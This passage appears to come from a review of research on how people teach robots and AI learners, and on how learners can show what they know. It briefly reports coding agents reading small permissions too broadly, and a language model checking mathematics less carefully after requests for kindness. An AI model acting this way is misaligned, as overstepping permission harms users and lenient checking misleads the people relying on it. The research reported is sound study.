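Hilpert and colleagues found the same delay when they simulated the cleaning task on a grid of 64 tiles. The robot made large updates during about its first 2,400 steps, before the rate of reward visibly rose. On successful routes, the largest updates moved back from the exit towards the start. The robot also kept revising its estimates after its performance had levelled off, so good behaviour doesn't mean learning has finished. Large updates don't always mean progress, however. Breaking a vase produced the largest on average, and these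 continued late in training because the robot hit vases too rarely to learn to expect the penalty.

### Experience with a different learner

Teachers also bring expectations from teaching other learners, such as children, dogs or the last robot they trained. In *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, Rabinowitz (2019) compared neural networks that started from scratch with networks that had already practised on many similar tasks, a method known as meta-learning. Both kinds were tested on the same tasks.

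One task had five situations, each with a different correct action. Networks that started from scratch took about 400 times as many steps to learn the fifth situation as the first, because learning one situation interfered with exploring the others. Practised networks took only 4.3 times as many. A teacher used to practised networks would probably decide that a network starting from scratch had stopped learning, when it only needed more steps.

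Rabinowitz suggests that such differences could explain why people's feedback misled the virtual dogs in Ho and colleagues' work. That seems doubtful, because Fido's loop wasn't a stage on the way to the right behaviour. Rabinowitz's study also had no human teachers, but its results show that people can't safely judge one learner's progress by another's, even when both end up with the same skill.

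### What people believe about language-model agents

The practised networks learned each new task without changing their weights, the numbers set during training. They kept what they learned in a working memory. Assistants built on language models also keep their weights fixed during a conversation. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes the weights from two other places a product can hold information. One is the context, the text the model receives when it writes an answer. The other is external storage, such as saved notes the product can add to the context later. People who miss these distinctions may think that an assistant remembers everything about them, or nothing.

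In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China about chatbot memory, using ChatGPT as the main example. Some thought memory lasted only for one chat, which led users to open a new chat when the assistant got stuck on a bad instruction. Others thought their conversations went into the model's training data. A third group, often with some technical background, thought the assistant summarised conversations and saved selected points, which is roughly how such memory works. Many admitted they didn't know how it worked.

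People's beliefs about how an assistant remembers affect how they teach it. Someone who thinks memory ends with the chat may not realise that the assistant has saved a bad instruction and will use it again. Someone who thinks conversations retrain the model may expect a single correction to last for good. The second belief has some basis, since companies may use conversations to train later models, but that isn't how an assistant recalls a preference the next day.

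People also have beliefs about how literally an agent takes instructions. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals who had adopted AI early to write two briefs for a long project, one for a colleague and one for an AI. The participants gave the colleague goals and room to explore, but gave the AI detailed steps and rules for checking in. One expected an AI to "just steamroll right ahead". Nobody carried out the briefs, so the study didn't test whether these beliefs were right.

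A user who thinks of a coding agent as a literal executor would expect it to follow out-of-date instruction files too closely, as these agents do, but not that it would also interpret small permissions too broadly. A request for kindness can also affect how an agent checks mathematics, which most people wouldn't expect. Liang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 29.3% of incorrect solutions with notes from such requests in its memory, compared with 22.0% without them.

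Teachers may also wrongly assume that an agent will learn from an error message. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested this with six small language models that called software tools. After a call failed, the transcript included both the call and the error message, yet all six models became more likely to write the same call again. They repeated it exactly in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the failed call in the transcript, because the models tended to copy it. Larger models may behave differently, but a teacher can't assume that an agent has learned from a mistake just because the transcript includes it.

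Some misconceptions can expose private information. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal by Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), gives the example of a .gitignore file, which lists files that version-control software should leave out. A developer who thinks a coding agent can't read the listed files may let it send passwords in them to an outside company.

### When people correct themselves

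People revise their beliefs, especially when they can see that they were wrong. In Jones and colleagues' main experiments, people discussed five questions with a language model that argued for assigned answers. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. They accepted advice 67% of the time from a model that had always been right, and 21% of the time from one that had always been wrong. Participants who didn't see the correct answers accepted advice 38% of the time from the model that had always been right and 48% of the time from the one that had always been wrong, so they trusted the wrong model at least as much.

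A similar difference appears in ordinary chatbot use. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reviewed 754 WildChat conversations by hand. Of 144 users who wrongly assumed that the chatbot had internet access, 26 made the same mistake in another conversation, and those 26 accounted for nearly half of all conversations with that mistake. The researchers suggest that people stop asking for images when the chatbot plainly can't make them, but keep asking it to read web pages because that failure is less obvious. People whose requests visibly failed may instead have stopped using the chatbot. Many current assistants can read web pages, so this mistake matters less now, but people can still miss other failures that look like success.

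Seeing the right answer isn't always enough for people to learn to predict an agent. Anderson and colleagues' participants saw the agent's choice after each prediction but showed no sign of improving over the 14 decisions. The decisions varied in difficulty, which could have hidden a small improvement. The participants also had to work out why the agent had made each choice, whereas Jones and colleagues' participants only had to learn whether to trust an adviser. The people who taught reward-maximising dogs had a similar problem, because they couldn't tell from watching a dog circle that their own praise was the cause.

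People therefore seem most likely to correct a belief when it soon causes an obvious failure and they can tell which belief was wrong. With an agent's saved notes, often neither is true. A wrong note may cause a failure weeks later in an unrelated task, and the user may blame the model instead of the note.

Training a model can help people correct their misconceptions about how it works. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), students trained a small language model, and mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model searches the web, fell from 37 to 10. The designer can also adapt the agent to its users. In *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2025), people had conflicting beliefs about an information-seeking dialogue system, so no single fixed behaviour would have suited everyone. The system worked better when it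 adapted to them.

### Questions for a pilot

The designer should include recordings from the middle of training, when behaviour and learning are most likely to diverge. She should ask for a confidence rating with each answer and compare the answer with what the learner does.

| Ask the teacher | Belief to look for | Compare the answer with |
|---|---|---|
| Did the robot choose that move? Is it learning anything? | Random moves mean that it isn't learning | The log of random actions and updates |
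| What will it do next from the start, and from a tile near the goal? | If it has learned anything, the start will show it | Its highest-rated action on each tile |
| If you praise this step every time, what will it do after 50 attempts? | Praise can only make it do the task better | A copy of the learner trained on that praise |
| Which of today's corrections will still apply in a new chat tomorrow? | All of them, or none | The agent's behaviour in a new chat |
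| You said it needn't ask before deleting this file. What else will it now do without asking? | It takes permission literally | Its behaviour on a riskier task |

The questions can change the beliefs they are meant to measure. A teacher who has to say whether a random move taught the robot anything may wonder about it for the first time. The designer should therefore let some participants teach without interruption, question them only at the end, and check whether they gave the robot different feedback from everyone else.

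## Make the learner show what it knows and ask questions

Questioning teachers in a pilot tells the designer what those teachers misunderstand, but the next teacher still can't see what the learner knows. The learner can correct some misunderstandings through its own behaviour. Ways to do this range from a few lines of code to a learner that tracks its teacher's beliefs, and some of the easiest to build have the best evidence.

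### Undo an action after a scolding

Sophie's first teachers may have held back from scolding her because it had no visible effect. Thomaz and Breazeal changed her so that it did. Whenever a teacher sent a reward below −0.25, Sophie updated her estimates as before and then reversed her last action if she could. If she had just picked up the spoon, for example, she put it down again. In *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback for a Social Learning Agent*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal argue that negative feedback is about what the learner should do next as well as what it has just done. Praise for picking up the spoon means that it was a good move, but a scolding often means both that it was a bad move and that Sophie should put the spoon back.

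Thomaz and Breazeal tested the change online with 97 people, who trained Sophie either with or without it.

| Average per person | Without undo | With undo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 6.94 | 4.37 | 37% |
| Failures before the first success | 6.40 | 3.87 | 40% |
| Actions before the first success | 209 | 165 | 21% |
| Actions in total | 256 | 224 | 12% |
| Different states visited | 48.3 | 42.0 | 13% |

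Every difference except the one in total actions was statistically significant, but the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to confirm an expected improvement.

Undoing could have helped in two ways. It gets the learner out of a bad situation, which is useful whatever the teacher believes. It also shows the teacher that scolding works, and MacQuarrie (2012), summarizing the Sophie experiments, writes that people felt less ignored. A designer could separate the two effects by testing the learner with and without undoing on a simulated teacher, which can't feel ignored. The designer also has to decide which actions are safe to reverse, since a robot scolded for handing someone a knife shouldn't snatch it back.

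### Give guidance its own channel

People had used rewards to suggest what Sophie should do next, so Thomaz and Breazeal let them right-click on an object to draw her attention to it. Sophie then chose at random among the actions that involved that object, but the click did not change her estimates.

Ordinary people who could give guidance trained Sophie with 55% fewer actions than people who could only give rewards. Sophie also failed less often, succeeded sooner and spent more time in states that mattered for the task. When an expert trained 20 agents by a strict best-case routine, guidance reduced the number of actions by 39%. The expert probably gained less because an expert wastes fewer actions even without guidance.

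In another version, people could reward Sophie herself separately from what happened in the kitchen. According to MacQuarrie, this evened out the amounts of positive and negative reward, so some of the earlier praise was probably encouragement. A learner that receives encouragement separately can leave it out of its estimates.

### Show the next action before taking it

Teachers can give better guidance if they know when the learner needs it. In a further experiment, Sophie paused before each action and looked for one second at the object of each action she rated at or near the top. A single glance meant that one action stood out, and several meant that she had no clear favourite.

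Thomaz and Breazeal compared people who saw these glances with people who didn't. Everyone could give guidance. When Sophie had three or more equally good choices, the share of all guidance that people gave rose from 36% to 48% with the glances. When she had three or fewer, it fell from 85% to 79%. These categories overlap, because moments with exactly three choices count in both. Removing the overlap gives a clearer picture:

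| Sophie's equally good choices | Share of guidance without glances | Share with glances |
|---|---|---|
| One or two | 64% | 52% |
| Three | 21% | 27% |
| Four or five | 15% | 21% |

The timing of guidance improved, but people still gave about half of it when Sophie had little to decide. The glances may not explain all of the improvement. In the version with glances, Sophie also waited longer when she had more choices, which gave people more time to click, while in the version without them her wait was always the same. The experiment also measured only when people gave guidance, so it doesn't show that Sophie learned faster.

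Thomaz and Breazeal found a clearer benefit with Leonardo, a furry robot with an expressive face. People taught it the names of three buttons and then asked it to switch them all on. With nine people, the robot followed their pointing with its eyes, nodded, and shrugged when it hadn't understood. With another nine, it looked straight ahead except when it was about to press or point to a button, and it nodded or shook its head only to answer a direct question.

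| Errors during the session | Average time with expressive cues | Average time without |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 90 seconds | 82 seconds |
| Two or more | 112 seconds | 293 seconds |

The cues saved no time when everything went well. But when the robot misheard or missed a gesture, they let people see the mistake at once. If people pointed at the blue button and the robot stayed fixed on the red one, they taught it the name of the red one instead. Without the cues, they often discovered the error only when the robot pressed the wrong button. The groups were tiny, and the researchers split them by the number of errors, which the cues may have affected. Still, a designer who tests only sessions that go well could easily conclude that such cues don't help.

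A learner can also accept feedback on an action before taking it. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes a version of TAMER that lets a humanoid robot called Nexi do this. People shout at a child who is reaching for something dangerous before the child gets hurt, and the paper proposes that a robot should be able to learn from the same kind of warning. The interface then has to make clear whether a scolding refers to the last action or the next one, or the learner will apply it to the wrong action.

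### Choose what to measure on the screen

The designer can put a number on the screen instead of using gestures. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues tried this with people training TAMER agents to play Tetris. One display showed how uncertain the agent was about its choices, and another showed how well it had performed so far. Both led people to train longer and give more feedback, but the agents played better only with the performance display.

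Li and colleagues explain this with the management maxim that you get what you measure. A teacher can lower the reading on an uncertainty gauge by giving plenty of feedback, even if it is careless, but she can raise a performance score only by making the agent play better. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests testing any gauge by asking whether a teacher could improve the number without improving the learner.

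Another option is to tell people how their agent ranks against other people's. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues report in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* that this can greatly affect both people's engagement and the agent's performance. Engagement tends to need help because people give a lot of feedback early in training and very little later.

### Signal learning that hasn't reached behaviour yet

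A performance score is no help in the early stage, when a learner is revising its estimates but still fails. Teachers who see only the failures may decide that it isn't learning. Hilpert and colleagues designed a signal for this stage, which they call Insight. It starts from the gap between what the learner expected from a step and what it then found:

δ = r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

Q-learning already computes a gap like this for every update, so the signal costs almost nothing. Insight is the average size of the gap over the last few steps, ignoring its sign:

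Insight = (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|)/n

Hilpert and colleagues ignore the sign because a learner can learn as much from a bad surprise as from a good one. They average over several steps, five in their simulations, because a teacher would easily miss a change that lasted only one step. Suppose a cleaning robot has learned nothing yet, and in its last five steps it hit a vase once, for a reward of −1, and nothing else happened. Insight is then 1/5, or 0.2. If it had found dirt instead, for a reward of +0.5, Insight would be 0.1.

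The agent could turn this number into a signal like a person's "aha!" expression, so that a teacher can tell whether a failing agent is still learning or has stopped. When the signal fades, she can stop teaching if the behaviour is good, but should step in if it is bad.

Hilpert and colleagues tested Insight in five runs of the cleaning simulation described earlier, with 300 attempts per run. The signal tracked the size of the learner's updates, but it does so almost by definition. No teacher has seen the signal yet, so nobody knows whether it would correct the misconception.

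The name "Insight" is also misleading. Suppose a teacher alternately praises and scolds the same action, at +1 and −1, and the learner has a low learning rate and ignores future reward. Its estimate will hover around 0, so each piece of feedback will differ from it by about 1. Insight will stay near 1, five times the value after the collision, although the learner is making no progress. It would be just as high if the learner were absorbing a wrong lesson. "Surprise" would be a more accurate label, and a teacher who saw it might ask whether her own feedback was the cause.

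Thomaz and Breazeal found that when Leonardo's face continuously reflected the robot's internal state, it looked much the same all the time. Full expressions that lasted two or three seconds and then faded worked better, such as raised brows and an open mouth when the robot began to form a task from something new. An averaged signal like Insight may also need brief, full expressions if it is shown on a face.

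### Predict what the teacher will do

The displays described so far suit a learner that acts while its teacher watches. During a demonstration the learner only watches, so its behaviour doesn't show what it has learned. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) had the learner make predictions during each demonstration. As soon as the teacher picked up an object, the learner indicated where it predicted she would put it.

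In an online test, 87 people taught an agent to sort objects into three bins. Objects near the bins belonged in the closest one, and objects further out belonged in the bin with the same shape. Everyone taught the task once without predictions and once with them. Different people had different learners but weren't told this.

| Learner | Effect of predictions on its performance | Effect on teachers' estimates of what it knew |
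|---|---|---|
| Started with no preference between rules | No significant change | More accurate for both rules |
| Started out expecting the closest bin | Better | No significant change |
| Couldn't represent shape | Worse | More accurate for the shape rule |

Predictions helped most when the learner started with a wrong belief that it could give up. Its teachers saw it send the outer objects to the closest bin, so they gave it more examples of outer objects, which were the ones it needed.

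Teachers of the learner without a concept of shape also gave it more outer objects and kept teaching it for longer. No number of examples could teach it the rule, because it had no way to express it. Its performance may have got worse because it fitted the shape examples using distance. The predictions did help these teachers recognise that it couldn't learn the rule. Recognising this saves effort only if teachers can act on it, so the interface needs to let them report that the learner is missing a concept.

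Everyone first taught without seeing the learner's predictions, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The researchers chose this order because people who had already seen the predictions would have known how the learner worked. They tried to limit the effect of practice with a practice task and a quiz. Practice also wouldn't explain why the benefit depended on the type of learner.

Huang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 17 people and a real robot, which turned its head towards the bin it expected. They deliberately didn't explain the gesture. Nine people understood that it was connected with what the robot believed, and their robots learned better with it. The others thought the robot was nodding or looking at where the object had come from, and the gesture didn't help them. The robot also turned its head more slowly when it was less sure, but almost nobody noticed.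 A sentence explaining the gesture would probably have helped.

### Let the learner choose a question

In *active learning*, the learner chooses which example the teacher labels. Suppose a robot is learning the word "red" and its teacher has shown it one example, a small red circle. Seven rules fit this example, because the word could refer to the colour, the size, the shape, any two of these or all three.

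The robot would learn nothing by asking about a large green square, because all seven rules predict "no". It does better to ask about a small green circle. Three of the rules predict "yes" and four predict "no", so either answer will rule out at least three. If the teacher answers "no", the four remaining rules all involve red. The robot can then ask about a large red circle and a small red square, and if both answers are "yes", only "red" is left. The robot treats its possible rules as a committee and asks about the object that splits their predictions most evenly.

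In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz had a humanoid robot called Simon ask questions as it learned words such as "snowman" from pairs of paper shapes. Simon couldn't speak, so it asked about an example by pointing at one of the two shapes in front of it, looking towards a group of possible replacements and lighting up its ears in the colour it wanted.

In a pilot with nine people, seven saw these gestures, but only two realized the gestures were questions. Some of the others thought Simon was pointing at a shape that mattered, or that red ears meant it was angry.

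| Teachers | Average accuracy of learned words | Average teaching time |
|---|---|---|
| Understood the questions (2) | 93.75% | 20.3 minutes |
| Saw no questions (2) | 79.5% | 24.6 minutes |
| Misunderstood the questions (5) | 70.8% | 31.9 minutes |

With so few people, none of these differences is statistically significant, and the two who understood may have been better teachers. But the pattern suggests that a confusing question can be worse than none. People who saw no questions worked through the possibilities systematically. Those who misunderstood the questions seemed to assume that Simon was keeping track, and 30% of their examples taught it nothing new, compared with 16% for people who saw no questions.

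The two teachers who understood Simon's questions both wanted more say in the lesson. One answered every question and taught all four words perfectly, but when the questions stopped, this teacher grew sceptical and kept testing Simon. The other thought the questions were inefficient and sometimes wanted to "disobey" them. The people whose robot never asked anything wished that it would, or that they could ask it what it didn't understand.

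In a follow-up study, the same group varied who controlled when Simon asked questions. Twenty-four people taught Simon, which asked a question on every turn, only under certain conditions, only when the teacher invited one, or never. Simon learned better when it asked questions in any of the three ways than when it never asked, and people also preferred this, but each way had drawbacks. So people object to constant questions mainly because they want control, and a designer can address this by letting the teacher decide when to take a question.

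The kind of question matters too. Huang and colleagues note that a robot can ask for a label, a new demonstration or information about a feature. In the example above, asking "Does size matter?" is no better than a good label question, because it also leaves three or four of the seven rules possible. Asking "What makes it red?" could identify the rule in one answer, but only if the teacher can put the rule into words and the robot can understand them.

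### Why a well-informed teacher can do better

The answer to a yes-or-no question can rule out at most half of the possibilities on average, however the learner chooses the question. A teacher who already knows the answer doesn't face this limit.

Suppose a robot has to learn how high its owner can reach, to the nearest centimetre, within a range of 128 cm. If it always asks about the middle of the remaining range, it needs seven questions. Its owner can teach it with two examples, the highest point she can reach and a point one centimetre above it.

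In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2027) take this as the reason to let the teacher choose the examples. But to choose well, she has to know what the learner already knows, and Simon's teachers mostly didn't. Except for the one who answered every question, their estimates of how well Simon had learned each word were unrelated to how well it had. Questions are therefore most valuable when the teacher has lost track of what the learner knows, and showing her this may reduce the need for them.

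### Work out what the teacher believes

A teacher can't read everything a learner knows, so the learner has to choose what to tell her. In the most ambitious designs, the learner chooses by estimating what the teacher already believes about it. Psychologists call this a *second-order theory of mind*, which means having beliefs about what someone else believes about a mind, including one's own.

In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) built such a learner for a card game. The teacher sorts cards into two bins by a hidden rule, such as red cards in one bin, blue in the other and green in either. People tend to keep showing red and blue cards because these match the rule. They forget that the learner may still think the rule is about shape, and that they need to show other cards to exclude that possibility.

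After each card, the learner states what it is least sure of, such as whether the rule is about colour. It also keeps several models of the teacher, some of which include this bias towards matching cards. If her choices fit a biased model and she seems to overestimate what the learner knows, it adds a second statement. This acknowledges what she is trying to teach and names another possibility she hasn't yet ruled out.

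Thirty people taught this learner and two simpler ones, which could also make two statements at a time but had no model of the teacher. One of the simpler learners did so when the first learner would have, and the other did so at random moments. This let the researchers separate the effect of timing from the effect of content.

People chose more informative cards after the learner's two-part statements than they did with either of the simpler learners. Well-timed statements also did better than randomly timed ones. People rated the full learner's feedback as more useful, at 3.62 on average compared with 3.14 for each of the others.

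The practical benefits were weaker. People tried to stop teaching before the learner knew the rule only slightly less often, and the difference wasn't significant at the usual threshold. They weren't significantly faster or more confident, and many said the learners seemed alike. Callaghan and colleagues think the game was so simple that many people learned to teach it well whichever learner they had. That's reasonable, but it means the case for modelling the teacher depends on harder tasks, which nobody has tested in this way.

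### When someone else has been teaching

Mirenzi and Admoni looked at a problem that even a perfectly rational teacher would have. If a family shares a robot, each person misses some of its lessons. Suppose the robot has eight equally likely hypotheses about where the mug goes, and while one teacher is out, someone else rules out six. The first teacher then returns and gives an example that rules out four of the original eight. If all four had already been ruled out, the robot learns nothing from her example.

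They measure how out of date she is in bits, where one bit is a factor of two. She thinks the robot has eight ideas when it has two, a factor of four, so she is two bits behind. The robot can update her with an "understanding statement", which shows two arrangements of the table and marks the one the robot believes is better. The simplest version summarises the robot's average belief. In the targeted version, the robot picks the true statement that will correct her outdated picture the most.

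In simulations with four teachers taking turns, the number of rounds grew in proportion to the number of features the robot had to learn about. For 20 features, their rates imply roughly these totals:

| Who chose the examples | Rounds to learn the task well |
|---|---|
| The learner | 32 |
| Teachers who missed each other's lessons | 22 |
| The same, with targeted statements | 19 |
| Teachers who always knew what the learner knew | 16 |

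Plain summaries helped with 10 features but not with 20 or more.

The researchers then had 101 people teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup. Each person alternated with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. Robots that made targeted statements ended up closer to the right arrangement than robots that gave summaries or said nothing, but the effects were small, at 0.24 and 0.30 standard deviations. In their own turns, people improved the robot more when it made targeted statements than when it said nothing, but not significantly more than when it gave summaries.

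This task had only nine features, so the result is consistent with the simulations. For a small task, the designer can start with a summary of what the learner believes, which needs no model of the teacher. She should consider targeted statements when the task is large and several people share the teaching.

### How displays mislead

A display can show more than people can use. Anderson and colleagues' participants sometimes predicted an agent's behavior least accurately when they had the most information about it, and the dog trainers who could preview the effect of their feedback were hardly more successful than the others. Callaghan and colleagues had their learner mention one part of the rule in each statement, and added a second only when the teacher seemed to need it. A good rule of thumb is to show whatever would change the teacher's next example and leave the rest for people who ask.

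A learner can also show confidence when it is wrong. Simon measured its confidence by how far its possible rules agreed, but a learner can only compare rules it can represent. If a robot can represent colour and size but not shape, and its teacher uses red circles and blue squares to teach "circle", the robot will become certain that the word means "red". Its nod will accurately show that confidence, but the teacher can't rely on it to judge whether the lesson has worked. The designer should therefore let the teacher test the learner on new examples as well as see how sure it is.

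People respond to a robot's expressive behaviour as they would to a person's, which creates a different problem. One of Simon's teachers said he sometimes gave in to its requests out of pity, and another felt bad when she learned she had been ignoring its questions. Hilpert and colleagues warn that an emotional display could make a robot seem more capable or sentient than it is, and that someone could use signs of distress to extract more feedback. They try to prevent this by tying the expression to a real quantity in the algorithm. This keeps the robot from faking progress, but it doesn't stop people from reading a surprised face as a sign of understanding.

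The easiest safeguard is to show people the display before they teach and ask them what it means and what they would do next. An afternoon of such testing would have revealed the problem with Simon's ears.

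## Help people teach better

A teacher who knows exactly what the learner believes may still not know which example to show next. The designer can tell her how to choose one, or let her practise until she chooses well. Both approaches change how she teaches without changing the learning algorithm.

### Two examples in place of hundreds

The robot needed seven questions, or two examples that its owner chose herself, to find out how high she could reach. If it instead watched her reach for things at random heights in the same 128 cm range, it would need about 255 attempts to find her limit to within one centimetre. Her limit must lie between the highest point she has reached and the lowest point she has missed, and after n random attempts that gap averages about 2/(n + 1) of the range. Most of the attempts give the robot no new information, because they are so far from her limit that it could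 already predict the result.

People don't naturally teach this way. *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014) describes an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which people taught a boundary on a line. Most started from the two ends, and nobody went straight to the boundary. Starting with obvious cases makes sense with a child and suits some algorithms, but it wastes examples on a learner that puts the boundary between the two closest examples on opposite sides.

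### How far people fall short

When a concept has several features, the best set of examples is harder to find. In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz asked 24 people to teach the robot Simon the word "house", meaning a pink triangle above a square. The size of each piece and the colour of the square didn't matter.

Any of the six features might matter, so one example of a house leaves 2⁶, or 64, possible rules. The best second example is a house that differs in all three irrelevant features, which leaves eight. The teacher then shows three near misses, each with one essential feature wrong. Each near miss halves the number of remaining rules, so five examples are enough to identify the rule.

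Only six of the 24 people left Simon with a single rule, using 10.7 examples on average. Fourteen people, including those six, taught it to classify every pair of shapes correctly. Only two people ever showed a house that changed every irrelevant feature at once, and only about a third of the counterexamples were as informative as possible.

In a follow-up, 20 people taught a virtual Simon "house" without advice, then "ice cream" with advice. For "ice cream", Cakmak and Thomaz told half of them to use as few examples and questions as possible, and gave the other half the strategy above in three steps. They scored the results, with 1 meaning that the robot recognised every ice cream and nothing else. Over the first five examples, the score averaged 0.52 for people told only to be efficient and 0.72 for those given the strategy. A perfect teacher would have averaged 0.82.

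But only one of the ten people with the strategy finished in five examples, and only three left Simon with a single rule. Without any advice, eight of the 20 had managed that with "house". Most people got the positive examples right but went wrong on the near misses by changing the same feature again. For example, once a pink cone has shown that the cone's colour matters, a green one adds nothing.

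### Advice that fits in a few sentences

The 2014 study tested the same strategy online with 160 people, who taught a program to recognise types of cartoon face. For example, a face counted as angry if it had raised outer eyebrows and a downturned mouth, whatever its other features.

| | Without advice | With the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Left the program with a single rule | 17 of 80 | 41 of 80 |
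| Did so in the fewest possible examples | 1 of 80 | 17 of 80 |
| Accuracy after that number of examples | 39% | 82% |

The program answered only when all its remaining rules agreed, so the teachers who got no advice had left it undecided rather than wrong. These teachers were motivated, since the researchers had offered them a bonus for training the best robot with the fewest examples.

Of the 80 people with the strategy, 57 said they had no trouble following it, but only 17 followed it perfectly. At least 40 people therefore made mistakes without noticing. Some others said it was hard to remember the original face, or which features they had already changed. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest keeping earlier examples on the screen so that people can start from a copy. They also suggest having the teacher give the two positive examples, which people find easy, and having the learner then change one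 feature at a time and ask whether the result still counts. This takes no more examples than the full strategy.

For many learners, nobody knows the best sequence of examples, but a rule of thumb can still help. Cakmak and Thomaz told people to vary their examples and choose ones that were easy to confuse with the other category. People who got this advice while teaching a program to recognise polar bears chose more pictures of other animals in snow. After five examples, their programs were significantly more accurate than those of people without the advice, although both groups ended up close to perfect. Some people also chose a panda, which is easy for a person to confuse with a polar bear, but this program compared only colours.

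Cakmak and Thomaz argue against correcting that mistake by explaining the algorithm properly, because this would take a long time and even a theoretician finds it hard to derive the best strategy from the algorithm. Practical advice is quicker, and the designer has to write it only once for each learner because it depends on the learner and not on the concept.

### Practise until it becomes a habit

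Some teaching skills are hard to convey in words, and people can lack them without knowing it. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) scripted simulated demonstrations that all completed the task. When the path, grip and pace were consistent, a robot trained on 30 demonstrations grasped an object in 87.5% of attempts. When any one of these varied, the success rate fell to 10% or less.

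The researchers then trained ten novices to demonstrate consistently. During 90 practice demonstrations, a headset showed them a corridor to move through, the correct grip angle and a speed bar. Another ten people practised just as much without these cues. Everyone then recorded new demonstrations without help, and the researchers trained a separate policy on each person's recordings for each task. The table shows how often the robot succeeded.

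| Task | Guided practice | Unguided practice |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a prism, before practice | 14% | 17% |
| Lifting a prism, after practice | 75% | 15% |
| Lifting a cube, before practice | 22% | 22% |
| Lifting a cube, after practice | 91% | 25% |
| Putting two objects in a bowl in order | 55% | 0% |
| Reaching round an obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% |
| Lifting five kinds of fruit, two months later | 84.6% | 45.6% |

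The groups were small, but the differences were large. People had practised with guidance only on the prism, so they had learned something more general than one movement. Practice without guidance didn't help, presumably because people got no feedback on what was wrong with demonstrations that had succeeded.

Experts designed the cues for one algorithm and one robot, though, and nobody has tested whether the same habits help people teach others. A third group of ten people got live warnings about speed, collisions and similar problems while recording, and their robots did little better than the unguided group's. Those warnings covered different things from the training cues, so the comparison doesn't show that training beats live help in general.

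People can also learn to give numerical rewards. In *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025), 20 people scored eight movements of a robot arm that had to reach a point. Half of them practised with a second bar on the screen that showed the ideal score. This group's scoring errors fell by 83%, and the errors in the robot's path fell by 89%. On a new task, reaching a line, their scoring errors fell by 64%. The robot's errors fell by 70%, but this drop was not significant (p = 0.27), though the abstract reports it as a finding.

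The ideal scores were not what most teachers would give. They followed the formula

reward = −0.01 × (distance from target² + length of movement²)

with both lengths in millimetres. From 30 mm away, a 20 mm movement scores −0.01 × (900 + 400) = −13, whether it goes towards the target or away from it. This works because the learner looks ahead and finds out for itself that being closer pays better. Fido's owner would have praised the movement towards the target. The training taught people to stop commenting on each action and supply the kind of reward that a reward-maximising learner needs.

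### Tell people when a lesson went wrong

A teacher can also teach the wrong thing by accident. If she wants to teach "large" but the robot learns "small", a message that it has learned something will encourage her to carry on. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) tried to prevent this by comparing what the robot learned with what the teacher intended.

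They had 150 people teach a virtual robot to solve a puzzle like Sudoku, with tokens that varied in colour, shape and size. In each of up to 25 rounds, a person showed the robot three tokens. Three blue tokens taught it "blue", and three different shapes taught it that shapes must be unique. The person also described the aim in up to ten words, which the robot never saw. A language model matched this description to the concepts the robot could learn, and a "supervisor" on the screen gave feedback based on the *Mental Model Mismatch score*:

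mismatch = 1 − (learned concepts that the teacher intended ÷ all concepts learned)

A score of 0 means a perfect match. If the robot learns nothing, the score is 1.

The formula doesn't fit one of the paper's examples. A teacher intends to teach unique shapes and unique colours, but her tokens have three colours and only two shapes, so the robot learns only about colours. The paper reports a score of 0.5, but the formula as printed gives 1 − 1/1 = 0, a perfect match, because it doesn't count anything she intended but failed to teach. Dividing by the number of intended concepts instead gives 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, but that version doesn't count anything the robot learned by accident. It's unclear which version produced the feedback in the study. Designers using this idea should report what the robot failed to learn separately from what it learned by accident.

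| Feedback (50 people each) | Average score | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the teacher's intention | 10.52 | 80.9% |
| Only whether the robot learned something | 9.54 | 73.4% |
| None from the supervisor | 8.88 | 68.3% |

Intention-based feedback clearly beat no feedback (p = 0.003), but its advantage over simple performance feedback is much less certain. Richter and colleagues' one-sided test of that advantage only just reached significance, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10. Performance feedback was not significantly better than no feedback.

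People who got intention-based feedback taught the robot more concepts as the rounds went on, and Richter and colleagues also conclude from this that they understood the robot better. People's own ratings don't support that conclusion. When asked whether they had a correct mental model of how the robot learned, they averaged 2.06 out of 5 with intention-based feedback and 2.28 with no feedback. Average frustration was above 4 out of 5 in all groups.

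The feedback may have been hard to follow. According to the paper, the supervisor used a running average of the mismatch over all rounds, so after nine failures, a perfect tenth round would lower it only from 1 to 0.9. Telling people "you meant shapes, but it learned colours" would probably be clearer than any score.

### Teach annotators the algorithm's assumption

People who compare clips of behaviour can also learn to answer as a preference model expects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with a driving game in which everyone learned how many points each event was worth. In one experiment, the screen showed the summed reward or the regret for each clip. In another, people learned to work out one of these quantities and practised using it to choose between clips. In a third, the researchers changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", they asked about "better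 immediate outcomes" (for summed reward) or "better decision-making" (for regret).
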